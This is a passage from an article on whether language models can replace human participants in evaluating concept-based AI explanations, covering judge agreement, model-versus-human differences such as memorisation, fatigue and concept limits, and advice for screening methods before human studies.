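Like a detection score, a match rate can be high just because one answer is much more common than the other. The correlation avoids this problem, and 0.74 is fairly strong. Jin and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5 and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. The choice between these two judges therefore mattered little, but both come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes.

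These results support using GPT-5-mini in place of people to decide whether a text fits a description, but they don't show that it could replace people in a test of whole explanations, such as *ConSim*.

Only the feature check among these comparisons involves concepts. Kenny and colleagues tested other explanations, such as similar cases and lists of important features. Hong and Roth tested written justifications, and Wang and colleagues tested LIME and similar examples. It is still unknown whether language models would rank complete concept-based explanations in the same order as people do.

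### Why a model may read differently from a person

The most obvious difference between language models and human readers is prior knowledge. It let the simulators in the *ConSim* replication classify texts without learning from the explanations. Kenny and colleagues faced the same problem in the teaching study, because the formula for blood alcohol is widely published. They replaced it with an invented rule about five variables named X1 to X5, so the models couldn't answer from memory. But the models then learned from different material than the people they were meant to stand in for.

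A model might also have memorised the results of the human study. Kenny and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reproduce the published ratings for the film explanations, and its answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (r = 0.21). This makes memorisation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a different prompt might have retrieved more.

People also get tired. Someone who has studied 20 explanations may skim the next one, while a model can answer every question in a separate request, so it treats the three hundredth the same way as the first. A person's attention may also drift during a single explanation that takes a minute to read, which a model can process with little computation.

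People can keep only a few concepts in mind, and Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed a limit of 32, but a language model's prompt can contain hundreds. A model could therefore do best with a large, detailed concept space that people would find unusable. It would then rank the wrong explanation higher, even if it interpreted every concept correctly.

Models also make mistakes of their own. Kenny and colleagues had a language model review 420 replies from the model improvement study, and it found that 21% contradicted numbers or rules in the prompt. The rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 43% for Qwen3-VL 32B. A weak model may therefore fail to benefit from an explanation that a careful person would find clear.

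Models may also receive an explanation in a different format than people do. In the film study, people saw one of the explanations as a table of ratings, but the models read a written description of a histogram. In the model improvement study, the models received a screenshot and text instead of the interactive program that people had used. Such results can't show which layout people would find easier to use.

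Some evidence suggests that models and people respond to similar considerations. In the recourse study, people had said they were willing to follow plans that seemed easy but not plans that demanded too much effort. Willingness ratings were reliably higher for 10 of the 14 models when the model's written reasoning described a plan as feasible, and reliably lower for 11 when it described the effort as disproportionate. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its rating, and Kenny and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

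### Screening methods before a human study

Despite these differences, there are strong practical reasons to use language models. *ConSim* cost about $7 to run, and no research group could recruit enough people to compare as many combinations of extraction method, concept-space size and wording. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers, which limited their human study to 50 starting questions and one model's explanations.

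Language models are also cheap enough to run that researchers can add controls a human study might have to leave out, such as the classes-as-concepts baseline, and can fix a leaky test before recruiting anyone.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement existing metrics and, where possible, to choose which methods to test with people. Researchers should start with a clear purpose for the explanation and include a condition with no explanation. They should also compare several model families, average over several prompt wordings, and collect answers until the results are precise enough to separate the methods or show that they are about equal. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 independent test cases.

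A small human pilot would help show how much weight to give a model's ranking of two explanations. The model is more likely to rank them correctly when people do much better with one than the other, and its ranking is weak evidence for choosing between them when people do almost equally well with both.

Screening explanation methods with a language model can discard some that would help people, and this error is easy to overlook because nobody tests the discarded methods with people. For example, an explanation that teaches people which symptoms a medical classifier relies on may add nothing for a language model that already associates those symptoms with the diagnosis. The explanation would then rank no higher than having none and be dropped before the human study. Researchers can check for this by including at least one low-ranked method in that study.
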